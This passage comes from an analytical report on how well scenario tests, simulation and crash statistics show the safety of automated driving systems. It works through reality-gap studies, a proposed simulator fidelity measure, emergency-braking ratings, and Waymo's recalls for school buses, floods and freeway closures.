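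Developers often know how frequently common scenarios occur, which is called their exposure. De Gelder and colleagues have estimated hourly rates for each category of scenario from recordings of ordinary driving, including a dataset that covers 6,000 km. Rare scenarios may not appear in a dataset of that size. By the rule of three, a scenario that never appears in 6,000 km could still occur as often as once in 2,000 km. Exposure also changes with new roads, roadworks and seasons. ISO 26262 avoids false precision by sorting exposure into broad classes, each about ten times as frequent as the next, but a risk estimate based on those classes can be wrong by a factor of about ten.

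Another option is to restrict the claim to "reasonably foreseeable" scenarios, the term used in UN Regulation 157. Nakamura and colleagues define this for each parameter as the range that contains 99 per cent of its distribution, and assume that the parameters are independent. With four parameters, as in the cut-in example, about 4 per cent of real cut-ins then fall outside the foreseeable range. That may be a fair limit on a manufacturer's responsibility, but passengers are still exposed to the excluded cases, which include some of the most dangerous ones.

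### Converting scenarios into miles

Regulators and the public understand miles better than coverage scores, and tests of a single scenario are easy to convert into a distance, as in the earlier example of 500 close cut-ins in 100,000 km. But the distances for different scenarios should not be added together, because the shortest one limits what can be claimed about the car's overall failure rate. Suppose a programme also includes 100 tests of a scenario that occurs once in 100,000 km, and 100 tests of one that occurs every 5 km. These correspond to 10 million km and 500 km. Even if the car passes everything, the results are no stronger evidence about its overall failure rate than 500 km of driving without a failure, because the common scenario could still contain a fault that appears about once in 170 km.

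The most careful conversions from scenarios to miles use weights instead, as Feng and colleagues did with their altered traffic. But the number of runs this saves depends on the car, the road and the model of how other people drive, so it isn't a general conversion rate.

Betschinske and colleagues describe the difficulty as a gap between microscopic risk, which a system poses in a single scenario, and macroscopic risk, the average rate of harm across all its driving. Scenario tests measure microscopic risk, while a limit on deaths per mile applies to macroscopic risk. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 that recommended a similar amount of test driving for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems. This amount was a practical recommendation and was not calculated from an acceptable level of risk.

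### A test of the dispute

The dispute could be tested by experiment. Before each software release, a developer could record a coverage score and a pfs calculated from scenario tests and exposures. An independent organisation would then count near misses in service, using a definition fixed in advance. If releases with higher coverage had fewer near misses even when the number of tests was the same, coverage would be evidence of lower risk. If only the exposure-weighted pfs predicted near misses, coverage would be useful for finding gaps but not for deciding on a release. If neither measure predicted them, developers would have to rely on road data for any claim about rates.

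Near misses are common enough to make this feasible. To detect a 20 per cent difference between two releases, at the confidence and power used in the earlier mileage calculations, the fleet would need about 280 near misses with the worse release and 220 with the better one over equal distances. The organisation should also classify each near miss by whether the tests had covered its type. If most were of types that the tests had covered thoroughly, the bins would be too wide or the tests too easy. If most were of types not on the list, and few types occurred twice, that would support Koopman's view of the tail.

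A quicker experiment would be to plant known faults in a driving system and give two teams equal testing budgets, with one team running random scenarios and the other choosing scenarios to increase coverage. The organisers would score each team by how much it reduced the pfs rather than by how many faults it found. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones in both exposure and severity, because the choice of faults can decide which team wins, as the two invented faults above show.

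## Whether results from simulation and test tracks hold on the road

Developers who rely on coverage scores assume that a car that passes a test would also cope with the same situation in traffic. If simulated rain scatters too little light, or a track dummy is easier to detect than a person, a developer can test every scenario on the list and still reach the wrong conclusion. Engineers call the difference between a simulated run and its real counterpart the reality gap. It can cause a false pass, in which the car succeeds in the test but fails on the road, so the fault goes into service. It can also cause a false alarm, in which engineers lose time on a fault that exists only in the simulator.

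Track tests are closer to road driving than simulation is because the vehicle, tyres and sensors are real. But the pedestrians are dummies, the other drivers follow instructions, and the road is usually clean and well marked.

### Sensors, vehicle dynamics and other people

A simulated sensor can give wrong readings because the virtual street lacks a detail, such as the shine on a wet cone, or because the sensor model handles light or radar waves badly. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* said shadows, reflections and materials are among the effects that are costly or difficult to reproduce. They also said a neural network can behave differently after it is compressed to run on the vehicle's computer, where it may also respond more slowly.

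If a simulator models vehicle dynamics inaccurately, the simulated car will respond to commands differently from the real one. For example, a simulated car travelling at 15 metres per second stops in 14.1 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If worn tyres limit the real car to 6.5 metres per second squared, it needs 17.3 metres, which is enough to turn a near miss in simulation into a collision on the road.

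It is hard to check whether a simulation reproduces the behaviour of other road users, because there is no single correct behaviour to compare it with. Simulated drivers may always let the automated car merge, while real ones sometimes close the gap. Recordings of real traffic do not solve this, because the recorded drivers were responding to a different car.

These errors matter only if they change the car's behaviour enough to change the test result. More realistic images may change neither, while a delay of a few hundredths of a second can turn a narrow pass into a fail. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers need evidence both that a discrepancy changes the car's behaviour and that this change alters the test result. They surveyed 235 studies published since 2018, of which 107 compare sensor data or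 perception results but only eight report pass/fail or disengagement rates.

### The same tests in simulation and on a real car

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), an early comparison, tested a small model car on an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of both. Three neural networks steered the car from camera images, which the researchers disturbed in 19 ways at five severities, for 285 tests in each setting. The car left the track in 197 simulated tests and 206 real ones, but it returned to the track in 45 of the simulated failures and only 15 of the real ones. When the disturbance changed brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the real car completed 7 of 45 tests, compared with 18 in simulation.

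Deliberate attacks on the images gave the opposite result. One network failed under 8 of 12 attacks in simulation but under none on the real car, probably because noise in the real images disrupted the attacks. The researchers had trained separate copies of each network on simulated and real images, so the differences reflect the training as well as the test setting.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated tests with track tests of a full-size car at a site in California. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The researchers built a virtual copy of the site from lidar scans and photographs, and varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. They then repeated selected tests on the track with a dummy. Of the eight track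 runs of tests that had been unsafe in simulation, five were also unsafe, and the car hit the dummy in one of them. Tests that had been safe in simulation were safe in 93.3 per cent of their track runs.

Five out of eight is a small sample, compatible with a true share anywhere from about 24 to 91 per cent. The second figure may also be less reassuring than it looks. If the same rates applied to 10,000 simulated tests, 100 of them unsafe in simulation, about 62 of those 100 would be unsafe on the track, but so would about 660 of the 9,900 that the car had passed. Simulation would have found fewer than a tenth of the unsafe cases. Fremont and colleagues chose their tests deliberately, so their rates need not hold for a larger set, but a developer who repeats only the simulated failures on a track would miss every unsafe case that the car had passed in simulation.

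The most informative recent experiment is in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), which compares four ways of testing a small car on indoor tracks with obstacles. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. In mixed-reality tests, software inserted virtual objects into data from the car's real sensors. The table gives the number of failed runs.

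| System and course | Real car | Full simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

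On an easier course, both systems passed every run in every setting. On the harder ones, the modular system passed one test in full simulation that it failed in the physical world. The end-to-end system failed in simulation but passed the physical test in the first room, and did the opposite in the second. Its network had been trained on real camera images from the first room, so the simulated images may have caused the failure there. They probably also left out the visual differences that made it fail the physical test in the second room.

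Chance could explain part of the modular result. If the real and simulated cars had the same failure rate, all four failures among the 16 runs would fall in one setting about 8 per cent of the time. Chance is less likely given a further test, in which the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then passed all eight runs, and the distance between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The planner and the simulated steering were good enough for this course, and the false pass came from perception that worked too well in the simulator.

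The vehicle model had its own errors. In left turns, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's was 0.81 metres smaller. In right turns the difference was only 0.16 metres, perhaps because engineers had calibrated the model on right turns. A model that matches the real car when turning one way may therefore be inaccurate when turning the other.

Mixed reality matched the real car best, but it had an advantage because it used the same car in the same rooms. Mixed reality also requires a real vehicle for every run, so a developer cannot run thousands of tests in parallel. Tests with a small car indoors cannot show how spray, high speed or long sensor ranges widen the gap between test and road results for a full-size car.

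### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Matching individual runs is useful for finding faults, but a claim about risk depends on failure rates. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose Risk Estimation Fidelity (REF), which compares the rate in simulation with the rate on the road. Let r be the estimated probability of failure per scenario from road tests and s the estimate from simulation. A simulator meets the standard if

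Pr(|s − r| < ε) > 1 − α,

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α is the required confidence. In their invented example, failure means a near miss, ε is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95 per cent.

The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, so r is 3.4 per cent. It has 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, so s is 2.25 per cent. The difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of

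√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) = 0.0088,

or 0.88 points. Under a normal distribution with this centre and spread, the difference lies within 2 points with a probability of about 83 per cent. The simulator fails the standard.

| Attempt | Near misses in simulation | Difference from the road rate | Probability of being within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 45 in 2,000 (2.25%) | 1.15 points | 83% |
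| Twice as many runs | 102 in 4,000 (2.55%) | 0.85 points | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 (2.9%) | 0.5 points | 95.1% |

More runs reduce random error in s, and more road tests reduce it in r. Neither removes a systematic error in the simulator, so the engineers in the example eventually improve the simulator, which then narrowly passes. They run another 50,000 scenarios and get a near-miss rate of 2.83 per cent, with an interval of 2.69 to 2.98 per cent.

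That narrow interval describes the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a rate of roughly 1.8 to 5.0 per cent, and more simulation doesn't narrow that range unless the engineers have other reasons to trust the simulator. The 2-point tolerance is also more than half the road rate. Engineers who repeatedly adjust a simulator until it agrees with the same 500 scenarios may be fitting it to chance variation, so they need fresh road data for the final comparison.

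REF can also accept a simulator that gets the right rate for the wrong reasons. For example, the real near misses might involve pedestrians while the simulated ones mostly involve lorries. The formula also treats optimistic and pessimistic simulators alike, although wrongly passing a system is more dangerous than wrongly failing it. Zhao and colleagues suggest changing this. Waymo's track check, described earlier, already guards against optimistic simulators by requiring the simulation to produce at least as many collisions as the track does.

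### Too few failures to compare

The method weakens as the car improves. Suppose failure now means a crash, and no crashes occur in either the 500 road scenarios or the 2,000 simulated ones. Both estimated crash rates and their calculated standard errors are zero, so the simulator passes at any tolerance, as would one in which crashes were impossible. Yet by the rule of three, the true road rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent.

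A stricter tolerance does not help without far more road data. If the car crashes in one scenario out of 100,000, a tolerance of 2 percentage points is 2,000 times the crash rate. Measuring that rate on the road to within 20 per cent requires about 96 crashes, which would take about 9.6 million scenarios to observe. A developer with that much data would have little need for the simulator to estimate the rate. The calculation also assumes a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when counts are close to zero.

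Zhao and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the example as a first step. In the abstract of their accepted conference version, however, they make the stronger claim that REF can "certify" the alignment of synthetic and real tests. The example supports a more modest use of REF, to reject simulators that are clearly wrong about common events. Near misses are frequent enough for this, but a developer would still need evidence that a simulator accurate about near misses is also accurate about crashes.

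Engineers can also use an inaccurate simulator to improve an estimate from road tests. A method called Sim2Val, which Lambertenghi and colleagues mention in their survey, relies on a statistical technique known as control variates. The engineers repeat each road scenario in simulation and calculate

corrected rate = r − c × (s − S).

Here s is the simulated failure rate in the repeated scenarios, S is the rate in a much larger simulated sample, and c is a chosen weight. If the repeated scenarios happen to be unusually hard, s exceeds S and the formula lowers the estimate. A constant bias in the simulator cancels because it shifts s and S by the same amount.

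With a very large simulated sample and the best choice of c, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent of the variance, so 500 road tests give as much information as about 1,400 would without simulation. A correlation of 0.3 leaves 91 per cent, a reduction hardly worth the effort. Both samples must come from the same operational profile. Rare failures are again a problem, because the correlation cannot be estimated from a sample that contains no failures.

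### How engineers validate a simulator

Engineers usually validate individual parts first, comparing simulated lidar returns with measured ones, or simulated stopping distances with those of the real vehicle. Some use chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray. They then run matching simulated and physical tests of the whole system, since small errors in timing, sensing and braking can reinforce one another even if each looks acceptable alone.

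The UN's guidelines on virtual testing recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones. They also recommend that developers justify any use of the model beyond the conditions they compared, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey. The second recommendation is harder to follow. If a braking model matches test results on a dry track at 40 and 60 km/h, it is reasonable to use it at 50 km/h, but using it at 100 km/h on a wet road requires evidence about how tyres behave in those conditions.

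How accurate a simulator must be depends on how its results will be used. Engineers looking for faults can tolerate many false alarms, provided they check each failure. Engineers choosing between two software versions need the simulator to rank them correctly, so an error that affects both equally may not matter. Estimating a crash rate requires the most accuracy, because every error in the simulator directly affects the estimate.

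Agreement between several simulators is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can share the same error, such as a flawed tyre model or missing reflections. Simulators that learn from recordings, including the world models described earlier, need separate checks of what happens when the car departs from the recorded path. Any validation can also go out of date when engineers retrain the driving software, replace a sensor or update the simulator. Repeating every comparison after each change would be slow, and researchers have yet to establish which ones engineers can safely reuse.

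Outsiders can rarely check this work because 188 of the 235 studies in the survey report no public code, data or other material. The survey calls for shared datasets that pair simulated runs with physical ones and count how often both passed, both failed, or only one passed. These datasets should include tests near the pass/fail threshold, where the simulated and physical results are most likely to disagree.

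### Emergency braking and the dark road

Evidence about how test scores relate to crashes is better for driver assistance, because many similar cars are on the road with and without the same feature. The most useful example is automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the driver fails to respond to something ahead.

In 2022 the IIHS found that cars with pedestrian braking had a pedestrian crash rate 27 per cent lower than cars without it. The reduction was about a third in daylight and on lit roads, but the IIHS found no difference on unlit roads at night. The IIHS ran its pedestrian test in daylight, so a car could earn the top rating without detecting anyone in the dark. The rating was accurate for daylight, but consumers could easily assume that it also applied in the dark.

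The overall figure also depends on where the cars drive. If they reduce pedestrian crashes by a third on lit roads but not at all on unlit ones, the overall reduction is about 27 per cent in a region where a fifth of pedestrian crashes happen on unlit roads. It falls to about 17 per cent in a region where half of them do.

Later in 2022 the IIHS introduced a night test with a dummy on an unlit track, run with both low and high beams. Only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating. The test gave manufacturers a reason to improve performance in the dark, but it did not cover every condition. In 2025 the IIHS tried dummies in reflective clothing like that of road workers, and two of the three cars it tested hit the dummy in most runs. Reflective clothing helps human drivers see a person, but it apparently made the dummy harder for those two cars' systems to recognise.

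Results from larger field studies are mixed. PARTS, a partnership in which car manufacturers share data with the US government, reported in 2025 that pedestrian braking reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9 per cent. This is well below the IIHS figure, although the two studies covered different vehicles and kinds of crash. Crash records do show improvement in the easier task of braking for a car ahead. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes between vehicles grew from 46 per cent in the 2015 to 2017 model years to 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023.

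Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for consumers, has also moved away from fixed test conditions. Its 2026 protocols vary them to check whether a system performs robustly. This makes it harder to tune a car to one dummy at one speed, though the variations still come from a list.

Euro NCAP also accepts some virtual tests. Manufacturers must first show that their simulation model qualifies, and physical tests then verify its results. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey, the procedure permits idealised perception, in which the simulated car is given correct information about its surroundings. A test run this way can show whether the car brakes or steers correctly once it has detected a hazard, but it cannot expose perception failures. In the 2025 experiment, such failures caused the modular system to fail four of its eight real runs on the course with obstacles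 on and after a bend, although it passed all eight simulated runs there.

### From braking systems to driverless cars

The finding about unlit roads matters for driverless cars too, because a system can perform well on average but bring no benefit in a particular condition. A developer may not notice this if the tests leave out that condition. Operators should therefore compare test results with crash records separately for darkness, rain and each kind of road user, where there are enough crashes to do so.

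The emergency braking figures themselves do not transfer to an ADS. Emergency braking acts in the last moments before a collision, usually after a person has chosen the speed, while an ADS can slow down much earlier. Many driverless cars also have lidar, which works in the dark. Their software changes often, so a crash record may combine several versions, whereas the braking studies could group cars by model year. Analysts also cannot compare thousands of identical driverless taxis with and without the ADS, so they have to rely on human benchmarks with all the adjustments described earlier.

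A stronger check would compare an operator's predictions with what happened afterwards. Waymo uses predicted crash rates when it decides whether to release software. Its reconstructions of fatal crashes compare the software with human drivers, but they do not test a prediction about the fleet's future crashes. To test such a prediction, an operator would publish the expected number of crashes of each type before a release, with an interval that allows for both simulator error and chance. An independent organisation would then count the crashes over a distance fixed in advance.

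Waymo's injury crash rate of about 0.67 per million miles implies 34 such crashes in 50 million miles, roughly three months of driving at its spring 2026 pace. Because of chance, the actual count would usually fall between 23 and 46. If simulation had predicted 34 crashes and the fleet had 60, the prediction would clearly have been wrong. But if simulation had predicted 27 and the true average was 34, three months of driving would probably not reveal the error. Counting near misses would reveal it sooner, provided the operator defined them the same way in simulation and on the road.

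## Whether a low crash rate shows robustness: recalls and failures of driverless fleets

A fleet can crash far less often than human drivers and still fail repeatedly in one kind of situation. Waymo reports that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than people would have on the same streets. But since September 2025 they have driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater, and between traffic cones into closed lanes, sometimes after the company had announced a fix. None of these failures is known to have injured anyone, so they hardly affect the crash rate.

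A rough calculation shows how little one such fault can affect a fleet's average crash rate. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo lists 12 traffic citations over seven weeks for a school-bus fault. At the roughly 2 million miles a week reported in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, that is one citation per 1.2 million miles. If one such violation in 1,000 injured a child, the fault would cause one injury crash per 1.2 billion miles. At its present rate, the fleet would have about 800 other injury crashes over that distance. Not every violation leads to a citation, but even ten times as many violations would add only about ten injury crashes to those 800.

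### What a software recall is

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to report it to NHTSA and repair it for free. This is a recall even if no car goes to a garage. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software itself, so the cars usually keep carrying passengers during a recall, and the repair may be complete before the recall begins. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (May 2025) covers software that Waymo had begun to replace in November 2024. Waymo calls its recalls voluntary, meaning that NHTSA did not order them.

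The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety, because a company that looks hard for faults and reports them promptly will have more recalls. Recall reports are useful mainly for the dates and causes they give, although the manufacturer supplies both.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. After the update, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified them as blocking it, and they drove on while its stop arm was still out.

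The perception system had recognised the bus in these cases, so the failure was in prediction and planning, and it occurred in a familiar situation. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and every car had a fix by 17 November. The company's chief safety officer said the updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*.

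The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. It had counted 19 violations, including one in which a pupil was still in the road, and asked Waymo to stop driving at times when school buses run. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described the software updates as "clearly not working as intended".

A later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Remote support failed, and so did a design that let one wrong answer send the car past an extended stop arm. Five other vehicles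 also passed the bus, which suggests that human drivers are a low standard in this situation, but one bus stop cannot show how often human drivers or driverless cars fail.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This doesn't prove that the original fault survived, because a car can fail at the same task for another reason, as the January case shows. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation can lead to a citation only if a police officer or a camera records it.

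### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but carried on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the flood washed a Waymo car off a road in San Antonio. The perception system had detected enough of this standard road hazard to justify stopping, so the main failure was in planning.

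Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. ISO 21448 allows a developer to make a hazard harmless by restricting the function, but this works only if the operator can tell in time where the restriction applies. Waymo's first limits were probably too loose. In May, with them already in place, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

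When Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing one. By October the company said it had fixed the problem. But in November rain stalled several cars on San Francisco's streets, and Waymo halted service for a day. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended service across the Bay Area before the next storms arrived. Suspending service before a storm is a sensible use of an ODD limit, but it also leaves the hardest weather out of the fleet's crash record.

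### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. One passenger told CBS News that his car had sped up in a construction zone that month and that police had chased it.

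In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two causes. Some cars did not recognise the construction zone (a perception failure), and others gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards (a planning failure). In Phoenix, the company's list of planned closures should also have kept the cars away, but it did not. Like the invented lane closure used earlier to explain robustness, these cases involved a known type of scenario and no broken part.

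The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. New software improved recognition of roadworks, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also provided more remote assistance. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars again entered closed freeway lanes, 11 times in all, including three after the company had further tightened its operating limits. On 5 November three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that another car tried the next day to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the incidents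 had recurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective action.

Waymo also suspended freeway service in its other states. It filed a second recall for closed lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy the next day. California will lift the ban once Waymo has shown that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. However, eleven entries are too few to rule out a collision risk as high as about 24 per cent per entry.

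### A police officer, a child and the Cruise crash

The other recall of 19 November concerned people directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at a junction, but something briefly blocked its view of the officer before a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The public description doesn't show whether perception lost track of the officer too easily or the planner was wrong to continue without a clear instruction. Waymo had completed a software update on 6 November. Officers directing traffic are a known scenario, and testers can easily add a passing lorry that blocks the car's view of them.

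In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, the most serious recent case to be judged against a reference driver. Waymo says the child ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle and the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. In the company's model, an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car reacted better than most people would. But the model assumes the driver was travelling at the same speed as the car, so it cannot show whether a careful driver would have been going slower outside a school. A child running out from behind a parked vehicle is one of the best-known scenarios in driver training, and if the car failed, it more likely drove too fast than reacted too slowly. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating.

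The crash that led to the end of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath. The car then pulled over to stop more safely out of traffic, dragging her about six metres and making her injuries worse.

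Earlier that year, Cruise had published figures in which its cars crashed much less often than human drivers. California suspended the company's permits within weeks of the dragging, partly because Cruise had not been open about it, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. A test programme that focuses on avoiding the first impact could easily miss how a car behaves after a collision.

### When many cars stop at once

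In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to much of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a junction with dark signals as an all-way stop. Many stopped and sent requests for remote help, but there were too few assistants to answer. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that cars stood still for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day. People had to move about 60 of them manually. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up firefighters on their way to the substation.

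Both planning and remote support failed. The cars had a rule for a junction with its signals out, but testing one car at one such junction would not show what happens when a whole city loses its signals.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars in a city, each car asks for help once every ten hours, and each request takes an assistant two minutes. Three or four assistants will be busy on average, so a staff of 20 is normally more than enough. If a power cut makes each moving car ask four times an hour, the cars will send far more requests than 20 people can handle. After half an hour, almost three-quarters of the fleet will be stopped in the road, waiting for an answer.

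More ordinary events have also stranded cars. Dozens got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of battery and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The city had announced the date and place in advance, so an ODD limit could have kept most of the cars away. In San Diego in November, a car stopped on tram tracks as the barriers came down. Its passengers got out, and it then reversed through a barrier, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. The transit operator is investigating why the car stopped there.

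A crash rate does not include these delays. J3016 defines a minimal risk condition for a single vehicle, so a stopped car may have reached that condition even if it is one of a hundred blocking ambulances.

### One fault in thousands of cars

Human drivers make many mistakes, but mostly independently of one another. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so a single condition can cause many of them to fail together.

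Let n be the number of drivers, p the chance that each makes a certain mistake on a given evening, and ρ the correlation between any two drivers' mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is np whatever the correlation, but the variance is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If each of 3,000 drivers has a one in 1,000 chance of making a given mistake in an evening, the average is three mistakes an evening. If the drivers are independent, the standard deviation is 1.7, so an evening with ten mistakes is very rare. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to 9.6. With a correlation of 1, almost every evening passes without a mistake, but on one evening in 1,000 all 3,000 drivers make it. Emergency services can cope with three blocked junctions a night much more easily than with 3,000 at once, although the average is the same.

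Waymo's freeway incursions show this clustering, as 12 of the 13 it reported for April and May happened on two days. If one car fails at a closure, the next probably will too, until somebody at the company notices and diverts the rest. The time between the first failure and a restriction on the fleet is therefore an important measure of safety, separate from how well any one car drives.

Clustered failures also make mileage statistics less reliable. The earlier calculations assume that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. If only a city-wide power cut can trigger a fault, the relevant sample size is the number of power cuts. A fleet may drive 200 million miles and experience only one, which is very little evidence of how it would handle another.

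Shared software also lets a company fix a fault across a fleet quickly. Waymo corrected the school-bus fault in more than 3,000 cars within two weeks of starting to install the update, and no one can retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. However, a software update can spread a new fault just as fast.

### Do old miles count for new software?

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come from many versions of its software, so using them as evidence for the current version requires an argument that nothing important has become worse. The school-bus fault, for example, involved a feature that avoided blocking buses. Earlier software had included the feature, apparently without this problem, but a change to prediction, in another part of the system, made it dangerous. The 100 million miles the fleet had driven by July 2025 contained no evidence about the fault, because the fault did not yet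 exist.

Counting only the newest version's miles leaves much less evidence. At 50 million miles a quarter, a release that stays in service for six weeks covers about 23 million miles. If a certain kind of failure does not occur in that time, its rate is probably below one in 8 million miles. If it did not occur in all 271.3 million miles, that limit would fall to one in 90 million. Older miles remain good evidence about parts that have not changed, such as brakes, but are weaker evidence about behaviour that depends on a retrained neural network. An assessor has to decide how much weight to give old miles for each kind of failure, since a single discount would be too generous for some and too strict for others.

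Developers use regression tests to check that an update has not broken anything that used to work, by running the new software on scenarios that the old version passed or on recordings of past drives. These tests are good at catching frequent faults in known scenarios, but less good at catching occasional ones. Suppose an update makes a car leave too early at 2 per cent of school-bus stops. Fifty suitable tests would have a 36 per cent chance of missing the fault, and 200 would have about a 2 per cent chance. If the simulated bus always leaves after a few seconds, even 200 tests may never keep the car waiting long enough to trigger the fault. Waymo did not explain in its filing why its pre-release tests missed the actual fault.

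A developer can also install an update in a few cars first. This exposes a fault only if those cars encounter the situation that triggers it. Cars testing a release during the summer holidays, for example, would be unlikely to encounter a school bus.

The school-bus repairs suggest that after a fix, developers should test the whole task, including the remote assistant's role, as well as the cause they corrected. A car that is no longer programmed to avoid blocking the bus can still drive past it if the remote assistant gives a wrong answer.

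The June recall covers systems going back to March 2022, so the fault does not seem to come from a recent update. It became important when the company extended its driverless service to freeways, where cars meet closures at high speed. City miles provide little evidence about how the cars handle such closures, and the human comparison described earlier excludes freeways.

Waymo had driven millions of freeway miles in tests and had also used closed courses and simulation, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. But the number of lane closures the cars met matters more than the number of miles they drove. If test cars met a closed lane once in 20,000 miles, 2 million miles would include 100 closures. Even if the cars handled all 100 correctly, they could still fail at up to about 3 per cent of later ones. At that rate, a larger service would regularly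 produce failures that had never appeared in the tests.

Waymo kept expanding during the autumn incidents, adding nearly 250 square miles of service in five areas within a week in late October, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Adding city streets does not necessarily make freeway driving worse, but each new area has its own road authorities, which announce closures differently. A list of planned closures that works in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence that the list for Nashville is complete.

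### The case for judging by average harm

On one view, road safety is about reducing deaths and injuries, and Waymo's cars appear to reduce injuries greatly. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the fleet's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as Waymo added cars. The company found the first school-bus violation through its own monitoring and fixed the fault within eight weeks. Critics can study these failures in detail partly because the cars record them and companies must report defects, while nobody files a report when a human driver illegally passes a school bus.

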